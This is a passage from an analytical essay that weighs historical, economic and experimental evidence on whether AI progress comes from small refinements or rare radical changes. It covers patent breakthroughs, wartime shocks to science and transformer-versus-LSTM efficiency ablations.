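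Lu and colleagues interpret the concentration as a danger to future progress. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between the main branches of computer science, 54% were into AI. Using nouns in titles and abstracts as a stand-in for ideas, they found that the share of new nouns rose after each breakthrough and then fell. The number of ideas in active use also dropped towards the end of each cycle, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. If a new principle has to combine ideas that researchers have neglected in favour of the present one, a crowded field could improve its current design quickly but take longer to replace it. That would delay transformative AI only if present designs can't reach it. New nouns are also a weak measure of ideas, since researchers can make a system much better without coining any.

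### Breakthrough patents

Patents have a similar problem, and the American patent office did not consistently record their citations until after 1947. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the wording of patents going back to 1840. A patent's score is its average similarity to later patents divided by its average similarity to earlier ones. For example, a patent with a similarity of 0.3 to later patents and 0.1 to earlier ones scores 3. A high score suggests that the patent introduced something that others took up.

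The highest-scoring patents, which Kelly and colleagues call breakthroughs, came in waves. The wave of the 1880s came mainly from electricity and transport. Electrical patents were prominent again in the 1920s and 1930s, along with chemical ones, and the wave after 1980 came from computing and communications. This pattern supports Schumpeter's picture of innovation arriving in clusters. The resulting index also helps to predict productivity, so a forecaster might hope to spot the next wave in the patent record before it shows up in economic statistics.

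But a wave of breakthrough patents may consist of many modest inventions in close succession rather than a large step, because some patents will rank at the top even in a field where every step is small. The electrical patents of the 1920s, for example, could include thousands of components that factories needed to give each machine its own motor. The scores also depend on how the texts are compared. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) found that similarity measures based on recent language models match people's judgments of patent similarity much better than traditional methods based on counting words.

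### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that newer ones were much less likely than older ones to make earlier work obsolete. The average disruptiveness of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and that of patents by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. If this finding is right, and if decisive progress needs radical innovations, transformative AI could be further away than one would expect from the growing number of researchers.

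Their index compares three groups of later papers. Let a be the number that cite the paper in question but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. The index is then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

It is 1 if all these later papers cite the new paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both. With a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20, it is 0.4.

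Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the decline was an artefact of the data. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show later papers citing those references, so b and c are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common for older papers. Suppose the true average stays at 0.02, but 10% of old papers and 1% of new ones lack their references. The measured average then falls from about 0.12 to 0.03, a decline of three quarters.

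Park and colleagues replied that a meaningful decline remains when they exclude papers without recorded references. Other critics pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. Longer lists raise c, because more papers cite any given piece of earlier work. If a is 30, b is 10 and c rises from 60 to 180, the index drops from 0.2 to 0.09 even though citations to the new paper have not changed.

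Even the original result is less discouraging than it sounds, because Park and colleagues found that the *number* of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed nearly constant while the total grew enormously. If transformative AI needs one or two radical discoveries, their number per decade matters more than their share of everything published. A constant number would mean that adding researchers had not brought such discoveries sooner, but also that they had not become less frequent.

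### Where productivity growth comes from

Productivity statistics come closer to measuring economic value than citations do. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) used employment data on all private American businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013 to separate three sources of growth. A firm can improve its own product, as Boeing did when it followed the 747 with the 777. It can take customers from a rival's product, as when the 777 competed with the Airbus A340. Economists, following Schumpeter, call this creative destruction. Or it can offer an entirely new variety of product.

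By one estimate, creative destruction supplied around a quarter of productivity growth, and most of the rest came from established firms improving their own products. New varieties contributed least. Most growth came from established firms rather than new ones, because firms less than five years old employed only a modest share of workers.

Nobody observes these shares directly, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred them from the pattern of job gains and losses. Suppose 100 plants employ 100 people each, and 500 jobs move between them in a year. If rivals displace whole products, five plants might lose all their workers while five others double in size. If all firms improve their own products at slightly different speeds, fifty plants might lose ten workers each and fifty gain ten. The data had fewer extreme changes than a model dominated by creative destruction would produce.

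This inference requires strong assumptions. Garcia-Macia and colleagues treat each workplace as a product or a set of products, so a new Walmart store may count as a new variety. They also assume that employment rises and falls with the quality of what a plant makes. If a firm used AI to improve its product while cutting half its staff, they would wrongly infer that quality had fallen.

The result is nonetheless evidence against the view that most growth comes from new firms displacing old ones. It is much weaker evidence about the size of technical steps, because an established firm can adopt a radical innovation. If a thousand established firms each use the internet to improve their products, the method counts a thousand separate improvements and no breakthrough. Statistics of this kind could look much the same during an economic transformation driven by AI, if the gains came in hospitals,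 banks and factories that had existed for decades.

### Has world growth jumped or accelerated smoothly?

The longest record that bears on transformative AI is that of world economic growth, which is far faster today than it was ten thousand years ago. Hanson attributes this to a few abrupt increases in the growth rate, while the economist David Roodman fitted a single curve of steady acceleration.

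In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides history into growth modes, each with a roughly constant growth rate. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. (The current doubling time is closer to 25 years.) The shift to farming made growth about 280 times as fast, and the shift to industry made it about 60 times as fast again. A third shift of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

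*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's more recent forecast that the world will probably enter such a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade. On this account, growth remains steady until the transition begins, so steady growth today is no reason to think that it is far off. The date is also hard to estimate from past transitions, because there have been only two.

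Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, starts from the idea that a larger economy can support more inventors, whose inventions make it grow faster still. If Y is world output and g its growth rate, a simplified version without random shocks is

g = s × Y^B

where s and B are constants. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. Starting from 3% a year, the next doubling takes 19 years, the one after that 13, and the third 9. The doublings become so fast that output reaches infinity after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Output can't really become infinite, but the result means that steady growth at today's rate would be the exception and not the rule.

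Roodman's median date for this explosion was 2047. In the simplified equation, that date would require growth of nearly 7% a year in 2020, more than twice the actual rate. World growth has been slower since the 1970s than it was in the 1960s, although the curve implies it should have sped up. Someone who believes growth accelerates smoothly has to treat half a century of weak growth as bad luck, or accept that the pattern has broken down.

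The two accounts differ most in how much warning they imply. If growth accelerated smoothly from 3% a year, it would reach 4.4% after 19 years and 6.4% after 32, so economists would have decades of warning. With a new growth mode, growth could rise from a few per cent a year to more than 1,000% within about ten years.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned the evidence that growth accelerated smoothly. Nobody counted the world's population before modern times, and many early figures are guesses. Some of these rest on their authors' theories of how populations grow. Estimates of economic output in those periods are even less certain.

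Published estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 300 million or more, a range wide enough to reverse the trend in population growth. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in AD 1500, the lower estimate implies that growth sped up from 0.04% a year before the year 1 to 0.06% after it, while the higher one implies that growth slowed from 0.04% to 0.02%. The estimates are therefore consistent with either smooth acceleration throughout the farming era or no acceleration until shortly before the industrial revolution.

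Defenders of smooth acceleration can answer that bad data should make us less certain of every theory, and that discarding the data is not evidence for sudden jumps. That is fair, but the case for acceleration then depends mostly on the last few centuries. If the industrial revolution was a single exceptional event, we can't infer from a growth curve or a sequence of growth modes that another is due. AI might still cause one, but a forecaster would have to estimate the date from evidence about AI itself.

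## Wars, revolutions and reforms as natural experiments

In a *natural experiment*, a shock hits some people or places and spares others that were otherwise similar, so the spared group gives an estimate of what would have happened to the rest without the shock. Growth figures for the whole world can't show whether upheaval slows progress, because many things change at once and there is no second world for comparison. Economists have studied several wars, purges and conquests as natural experiments, and their results allow a direct test of claim (b), that disruption slows progress.

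### The break-up of international science

The First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies, and made it harder to follow the other side's work. Stamps in Harvard's library show that before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry arrived 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. The break continued after the war because Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept their former enemies out of many international conferences until 1926.

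Because every scientist lived through the First World War, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that hadn't. Before 1914, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research even more, published 55% fewer than scientists who had relied only on leading work from home. These gaps had not closed by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war.

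Losing access to the very best work did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The groups that had depended on enemy research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

War disrupts research in many other ways, which could also explain the result. Iaria and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within the same field and camp, left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, and used obituaries to check that the affected groups had not died in greater numbers. The result held, but it is relative. It doesn't measure how much science the world lost, since the biologists' output may have changed too.

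The same war that cut American scientists off from German journals also helped some American inventors. It led their government to force the licensing of German patents, which let American firms use German inventions. Moser and Voena (2012), cited by Iaria and colleagues, found that American inventors patented more in the 1930s after this licensing.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

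A research group can lose its people or its equipment, and two shocks to German science make it possible to study these losses separately. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities, and some departments lost many scientists while others lost none. In the Second World War, Allied bombs wrecked some departments' buildings and missed others.

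In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found that losing 10% of a department's human capital cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the damage persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of physical capital cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Losing star scientists was especially harmful.

However, many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad, so the loss to German departments overstates the loss to the world. The worldwide loss matters more to when a technology arrives if anyone may invent it.

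Equipment may also matter more today than it did in the 1940s. *The returns to physical capital in knowledge production*, by Baruffaldi and Gaessler, follows scientists whose institutions suffered fires, explosions or floods. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost equipment and materials built up over years for a particular line of research produced substantially less for a long time. In older laboratories, where more of what was lost was probably obsolete, scientists were more likely to change direction and recover. For some of them, the disaster destroyed valuable equipment that had tied them to an old line of work.

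### American factories and laboratories in the Second World War

The economic historian Alexander Field disputes the common belief that wartime production made American industry more efficient. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing (output per combined unit of labour and capital) fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941. If the earlier rate had continued, productivity in 1948 would have been more than a third higher.

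In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that productivity fell by 5.1% a year up to 1945, a total of nearly a fifth. Manufacturers had made up only about half of that loss by 1948. Field blames the sudden switch to military products, which brought shortages, hoarding and stoppages. Factories did learn to make bombers more cheaply, but they stopped making most of them when the war ended, and what they had learned was of little use for civilian goods.

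The wartime figures depend on how one compares different weapons. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew farther and carried more. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices did not rise, but if it was worth only two, they rose by half. Market prices could not show which was right, because the government was the only buyer. Field therefore puts more weight on the comparison of 1941 with 1948, both of which he treats as peacetime years.

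Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, avoids the pricing problem by studying individual aircraft production lines. As orders surged, plants made more aircraft from the same inputs, mostly where they were already short of capacity. They improved their methods, bought more parts from outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. These gains are consistent with Field's figures, because industry as a whole can lose more by switching products than individual lines gain. They also show that pressure can speed up small improvements, which anyone who holds claim (b) has to allow for.

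The weakest part of Field's case is that he compares the United States only with its own past, and nobody knows whether the rapid growth of 1929–41 would have continued. It is also unclear how much know-how the country lost. Output per hour hardly changed between 1941 and 1948, while manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year. Much of the measured fall in total factor productivity therefore came from new plant and machinery that added little to output.

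In research, the war seems to have had the opposite effect. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, a new federal agency, paid firms and universities for work on radar, medicine and other military needs. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the agency funded and found that its spending set off technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

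The agency didn't choose its contractors at random, and strong research centres might have grown faster even without the contracts. A comparison between regions also can't show the national gain. If contracts draw a hundred engineers from Ohio to Boston, patenting rises in Boston relative to Ohio even if the country invents no more. But the study at least shows that a sudden, centrally directed change in research need not leave lasting damage where it happens. The agency added money and contacts to existing laboratories without having to break them up first.

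### French reforms in Germany

The best-known evidence that radical reform speeds progress comes from the French conquest of parts of Germany after 1792. The French ended feudal obligations, introduced equality before the law and abolished the guilds, which had restricted entry to most trades. In Cologne and Aachen, guild rules had delayed the adoption of new textile machines.

Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, compared 19 German territories, eight of which had been under French rule for between three and 19 years. They argue that the French chose where to invade for reasons of defence and ideology, not because some places had better economic prospects. Their main measure of prosperity is the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. The averages for territories west of the river Elbe, where the comparison is closest, are:

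| Year | Under French rule | Not under French rule | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

By 1850 the reforms had shown no benefit on this measure, but the gap widened after that. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that 19 years of French rule raised the urban share in 1900 by about 12 percentage points. They suggest that the reforms mattered most once industrial technology arrived and new firms could take advantage of it. They accept that the immediate effect of invasion may well have been harmful.

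The estimate for 1900 has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so taken alone it is compatible with no effect. The effects after 1800 are jointly significant at about the 5% level if large territories are given more weight, but far from significant if all territories are weighted equally.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute the history behind the numbers. They correct 31 of the 57 reform dates they consider relevant and drop the abolition of serfdom, because serfdom had largely disappeared before the French came. In the original data, the average reform had been in force for 32 years by 1850 in the occupied territories and for 16 years in the unoccupied ones west of the Elbe. With the new dates, the figures are 33 and 28.5 years. Most occupations also lasted only three to six years, which they consider too short to change how people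 behave. They say that only 5% of Germans lived under French rule for longer than that, though their own population figures imply about 14%. They attribute the later growth of industry and towns mainly to coal.

Acemoglu and colleagues obtained similar results when they left out the Ruhr coalfield, but several other regions also had coal. A more general problem is that the occupied west of Prussia already had more industry than the east before French rule, including a mechanised spinning mill that opened near the Rhine in 1784. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, examined incomes, wages and employment in several hundred Prussian counties and found no benefit from French rule after accounting for these regional differences.

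That finding is more damaging than the argument about dates because it rests on far more detailed data. But it compares French reforms with Prussian ones rather than with no reform. Prussia began to free its serfs and open up its trades after France defeated it in 1806. If the defeat prompted those reforms, France also influenced the comparison group, and comparing counties would miss that part of its effect.

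The evidence from patents is more favourable. In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (2023), Donges, Meier and Silva found more than twice as many patents per person in the German counties that the French had occupied longest as in unoccupied ones. For high-tech industries such as chemicals and electrical engineering, the ratio around 1900 was nearly four to one, according to London Business School's *When military occupation led to innovation*. The new legal code and the opening of trades seem to have mattered more than the end of serfdom. However, the difference in patents may partly reflect a head start. The longest occupations were in the Rhineland and the neighbouring Palatinate, and Edwards describes the Rhineland as the most advanced part of Prussia before any reform could have had an effect.

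The evidence that the reforms helped is therefore weak, but none of these studies finds that the reforms in general did lasting economic harm. This is evidence against the view, which Acemoglu and colleagues trace to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that institutions must evolve and that nobody can successfully design and impose them.

### When to spread decisions out and when to centralise them

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey offers a way to reconcile cases like these in his book *How Progress Ends* (2025). He explains in McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption* that progress needs two activities, which suit different institutions. Exploring new ideas works best when many people can make independent bets, because nobody knows beforehand which will succeed. Producing a proven idea on a large scale requires managers, standard procedures and central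 control.

The advantage of many bets is easy to calculate. Suppose that any one funder has a 10% chance of recognising a good but strange idea. With a single funder, the idea gets money 10% of the time. With twenty who judge independently, at least one backs it 88% of the time. A Soviet aircraft engineer had only a few offices to apply to, and if they refused, the project was dead. One venture capital firm famously turned down Google in 1999, but others invested. (The advantage disappears if all twenty funders follow the same fashion.)

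On this account, the effect of a disruption depends on what it breaks up. Frey thinks American antitrust cases helped the country lead in software and the internet by weakening IBM and AT&T before those firms could control the new markets. Japan, where industrial groups had kept outsiders away, fell behind in both. But he thinks Prohibition slowed American invention by closing the saloons where tinkerers exchanged ideas, and that people needed years to rebuild those networks.

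Frey's theory is easier to apply to the past than to the present. With hindsight, a country that centralised and then stagnated seems to have stopped exploring too early, but its leaders would have had to know that at the time. Frey believes that AI still needs an advance comparable to Watt's separate condenser, one that would let it rely on less data and handle new situations better. If so, it still matters that many groups try different approaches independently. But if present designs need only refinement and more computing power, a few large organisations may reach transformative AI sooner.

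Radical institutional change can also cause small technical steps. In *Inventing Ideas*, Khan (2020) draws on records of more than a hundred thousand inventors in Europe and the United States. She credits American success to a patent system that gave ordinary people secure and tradable rights in their ideas, while European governments favoured elites through high fees, privileges and prizes. The American system was a deliberate break with European practice, and she ties it to the American Revolution. Yet much of the progress she describes was incremental. So claim (a), that nearly all progress comes from small changes, is compatible with the part of claim (c) that credits radical reform of institutions.

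Robin Hanson, the best-known defender of the view that AI advances in small steps, writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people have often blocked big changes in some large region for a time, and that on average this has gone badly for those regions. He therefore wants concrete reasons to think a particular change is unusually dangerous before anyone blocks it, and he doesn't think AI's critics have given enough of them. He adds that authorities who block a change typically do so indefinitely, and that people would learn little about AI during a pause, because they learn about it mostly by using it.

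Hanson gives no data for the claim about regions. The guilds of Cologne and Aachen fit it, but a proper test would need a list of attempts to block change, including those forgotten because the blocked technology came to nothing. Poorly governed regions may be more likely to block new technologies, and they might have done badly anyway. A region that refuses a technology also suffers partly because its rivals adopt it, which would not happen under a worldwide pause. And an average over past changes is weak evidence about a danger that has never occurred, though Hanson acknowledges that each big change probably carries some risk of huge losses.

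### What broke, and for how long

| Shock | Main thing lost or gained | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up of science, 1914–26 | Lost contact with foreign research | Papers | About a third fewer in one affected field, still lower in 1930 |
| Dismissals in Germany from 1933 | Lost people | Scientific output of departments | Large, lasting fall |
| Bombing of German universities | Lost buildings and equipment | Scientific output of departments | Smaller, temporary fall |
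| American mobilisation, 1941–45 | Lost settled production and supplies | Output per unit of input | Lower in 1948 than in 1941 |
| American research contracts in the war | Gained money and contacts | Regional invention and employment | Higher until at least the 1970s |
| French rule in Germany | Lost guilds and legal privileges | Urban share, incomes, patents | Zero or positive decades later |

The harmful shocks mostly took away something that researchers or manufacturers were using, while the neutral or helpful ones removed restrictions or added resources. This distinction is more useful than the size of the upheaval, because the French conquest was as violent a break as most of the others, yet the economic data show no lasting damage from it.

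The result also depends on the period a study covers. Field's main comparison covers seven years and shows a loss, while the German studies cover up to a century and find either no effect or a gain. If researchers had stopped measuring German towns in 1850, they would have concluded that the reforms had no effect. But not every loss reverses with time, since the departments that lost their scientists did not recover even in the long run.

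Invention and output also do not have to move together. American factories became less efficient while the country's research centres were laying the basis for decades of growth. Claim (b) therefore holds for some shocks and measures but not others, which makes it too broad a rule to support a forecast.

### How far this carries over to AI

AI research differs from these cases, which makes some of the findings more relevant to it and others less so. A few firms train the most capable systems. They depend on advanced chips made mostly by one manufacturer in Taiwan, which relies on machines from one Dutch company.

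The 1914 study covered 8,734 scientists, so individual luck largely averaged out. There are only a handful of leading AI firms, so the effect of a shock depends on which firm it hits and how far behind the others are. If the leader's closest rival is six months behind, the leader's collapse delays the frontier by about six months at most, provided the rival keeps up its pace. A shock that hits all the leading firms at once could cause a longer delay.

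Contact between researchers is now harder to cut off in one respect, because a published paper reaches everyone within hours. But firms keep many of their best methods secret, and the 1914 study suggests that the very best work matters most. A political split that stopped researchers from changing employers or countries could therefore badly hurt groups outside the leading firms while hardly slowing the leaders.

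Losing researchers would probably do less harm than it did in Nazi Germany if those dismissed could join a competitor the following month. They would take much of their knowledge with them, though not their computing power or colleagues. The German findings apply more directly to researchers who leave the field or can't work anywhere else.

Bombed universities recovered partly because they could replace what they had lost, but AI firms can buy more chips only if someone is still making them. The natural rubber shortage of the Second World War is a closer parallel to a halt in chip production. By April 1942 Japan had cut the United States off from almost all of its supply, and the country had effectively no source of its own. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, the shortage lowered productivity and weakened the armed forces, even though people had widely foreseen the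 danger and knew that stockpiles or synthetic rubber could reduce it. A long interruption in the supply of advanced chips could likewise delay AI by more than the bombing results suggest, although researchers could keep improving their methods on the chips they already had.

The German reforms have the least bearing on when AI reaches a given capability. AI developers face nothing like a guild, and the main obstacles to new entrants are the costs of computing power and talent. Restrictive rules matter more in medicine, law and other fields where people might use AI, so removing them would mainly affect the date when AI transforms the economy. In Germany any benefit took more than half a century to appear. AI may spread faster than factories did, but a similar reform could easily take effect too late to change that date.

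A government might also spend heavily on AI research during an emergency, as the United States did with radar. The American record suggests that this could strengthen research for decades. But if the government also took over chips, power stations and engineers that other industries needed, it could speed up the development of AI capabilities but delay their use by ordinary firms.

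## Experiments on what made AI training more efficient

If a shortage froze the supply of chips, AI researchers could still look for better methods. How much progress they could make this way depends on what made training more efficient in the past, which experiments can help to determine. Anyone with a few suitable chips can train one language model using old methods and another using modern ones, then compare them, whereas historians can't rerun the 1940s without the Manhattan Project.

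The usual measure is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 100 units of computation and the new one needs 50, the gain is 2. For language models, performance usually means *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. To measure what one component contributes, researchers run an *ablation*. They remove the component or put its predecessor back, retrain the model, and see how much more computation it needs to reach the same loss.

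Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the total gain from the historical record instead. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss depends on a model's size, the amount of training text and the year. The computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). That pace implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. They call this extrapolation naive because their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. The computation used in training grew about a millionfold over the same years, so larger training runs contributed more than better methods did.

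### Taking a transformer apart

A 22,000-fold gain could come from about 72 improvements of 15% each, or from two of 150-fold each. To see which is closer to the truth, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far smaller than commercial models. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared how much computation each needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

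| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main computation, not after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW in place of SGD) | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| A newer way of marking word order | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

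Each of these gains is less than twofold, and they are generally smaller than those reported in the papers that introduced the changes.

The gains from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components to their 2017 versions at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much computation, although reverting them one at a time had implied about 3.5 times. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer compares the words in a passage with one another directly. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7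 times.

They explain that removing one part from a well-matched system hurts performance more than adding that part originally helped, just as a Model T engine would work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Ablation results therefore exaggerate what the refinements achieved together.

For some improvements that are hard to test in this way, Gundlach and colleagues use other studies to estimate further gains by a factor of about 2 from networks that use only some of their parts for each word, 3 from better training data, and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into pieces. That brings the total gain to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. The historical estimate is 290 times as large.

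### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Their transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs up to about 20 million. In both designs, loss falls towards a floor of about 1.9, which they treat as the part no model can avoid. The rest follows a power law:

avoidable loss = a × C^(−b)

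Here C is the computation used in training and a is a constant for each design. The exponent b is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer built to the 2017 recipe. With these exponents, halving the avoidable loss takes about 31,000 times as much computation with an LSTM and about 2,400 times as much with a transformer.

Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. It is proportional to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. The published curves imply these values:

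| Operations used to train the transformer | Computation an LSTM would need for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 times as much |
| 10^18 | 60 times |
| 10^20 | 280 times |
| 10^22 | 1,300 times |

(Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments.)

A *scale-dependent improvement* is one whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues found one other strong example, a change in how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. With ten times as much computation, their rule made the model 5.4 times as large and used 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow much more evenly. In the version that Gundlach and colleagues use,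 the same increase makes the model about 2.8 times as large and uses about 3.5 times as much text. Once training runs are large, a poor balance loses more efficiency as scale increases.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as the budget for 2023, their reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
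| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be calculated with logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300. Their share of the total gain of 3,360 is therefore ln(1,300)/ln(3,360) = 7.17/8.12, or 88%.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the part of claim (c) that credits rare radical changes with most of the progress. The transformer replaced the principle of the earlier design and, by this estimate, supplied nearly three quarters of the gain in efficiency. But the second-largest contributor, Chinchilla, was not a radical change. Its developers kept the same kind of network as in its predecessors and changed its size and how much text they trained it on.

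### Why a radical design can look like smooth progress

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training computation, so the full gain didn't arrive in 2017, when nobody was training models large enough to benefit from it. Training computation has grown by a factor of four to five a year. At 4.5-fold growth, the advantage rises by a factor of 4.5^0.33, or about 64%, each year, even without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar figure, 63% a year, for modern transformers. A chart of efficiency would show steady exponential progress, which someone looking only at the chart might attribute to a stream of small inventions.

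The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Compared with an older transformer, the same series of models has a constant advantage of about a factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero. A forecaster who hears that training methods improve by some percentage a year therefore needs to know which baseline was used, and whether the trend would continue if computation stopped growing.

Many estimates assume that better methods raise capability by the same amount at every level of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, makes this assumption but acknowledges that the true effect may depend on scale.

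### How firm is the result?

The largest uncertainty is the extrapolation. The experiments stop at around 10^17 operations, so the figure of 3,360 depends on straight-line trends continuing over a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computation. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured losses at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. (The paper's abstract gives a different total, 6,930.) If the total is 485 and the other gains stay the same, the transformer's own gain is about 50 instead of 352. The transformer would still be the largest contributor, accounting for more than 60% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

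The estimate also depends on which training budget is used to represent the year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of the time used around 10^25 operations. Extending the same curves that far would raise the gain from the transformer and better balance almost tenfold, to about 12,000.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings at each size might have given the LSTM a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and they mention that experts long considered SGD much worse than rival optimizers for transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. Earlier experiments had mixed results. In speech recognition, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but a study of translation found that transformers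 and mixed LSTM-transformer designs improved at similar rates with more data.

Ho and colleagues had already used their historical data to estimate the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, or about 20% of all progress on a logarithmic scale. Even for a budget of 10^22 operations, where the later experiments imply a gain in the hundreds, their estimate was 6.6-fold. Part of the reason is that their main formula assumes that the transformer cuts avoidable loss by a fixed percentage, so it can't capture an advantage that grows steeply with scale. They also had no very large LSTMs to compare with, because nobody trained any. Their data therefore can't rule out a gain in the hundreds, but that figure depends on a prediction of how very large LSTMs would have performed.

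The refinements' share may be somewhat higher than 12%. Updating the 2017 recipe raised the transformer's exponent from 0.089 to 0.093, a change that Gundlach and colleagues treat as too small to matter. But between 10^15 and 10^22 operations, that difference would double the refinements' gain and raise their share to about 19%.

The experiments also left out improvements in training data, because they used one collection of web text throughout. The reconstructed gain of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate, and better data could explain some of the difference. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looks at attempts to reproduce GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The programmer Andrej Karpathy matched its largest version on one test with less than a third of the training text, but he also avoided training on the same text many times. Gundlach guesses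 that better data accounts for a gain of only two to four times, and that people have also become much better at using data.

Finally, the comparison treats the transformer as one step, although its ingredients already existed, as Ruthenis's critics pointed out. Translation networks had used attention, the mechanism for comparing words directly, since 2014, and image networks had used shortcut connections between layers since 2015. If an LSTM with attention and shortcuts already had a steeper curve, some of the 352-fold gain belongs to those earlier steps. Testing the intermediate designs at several sizes would show how much. Until someone does that, the experiments show that replacing one design with another made training much more efficient, but not that a single insight was responsible.

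### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that Ruthenis's critics cited, appears to show the opposite pattern. Programmers compete to train a small transformer to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight identical chips. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement.

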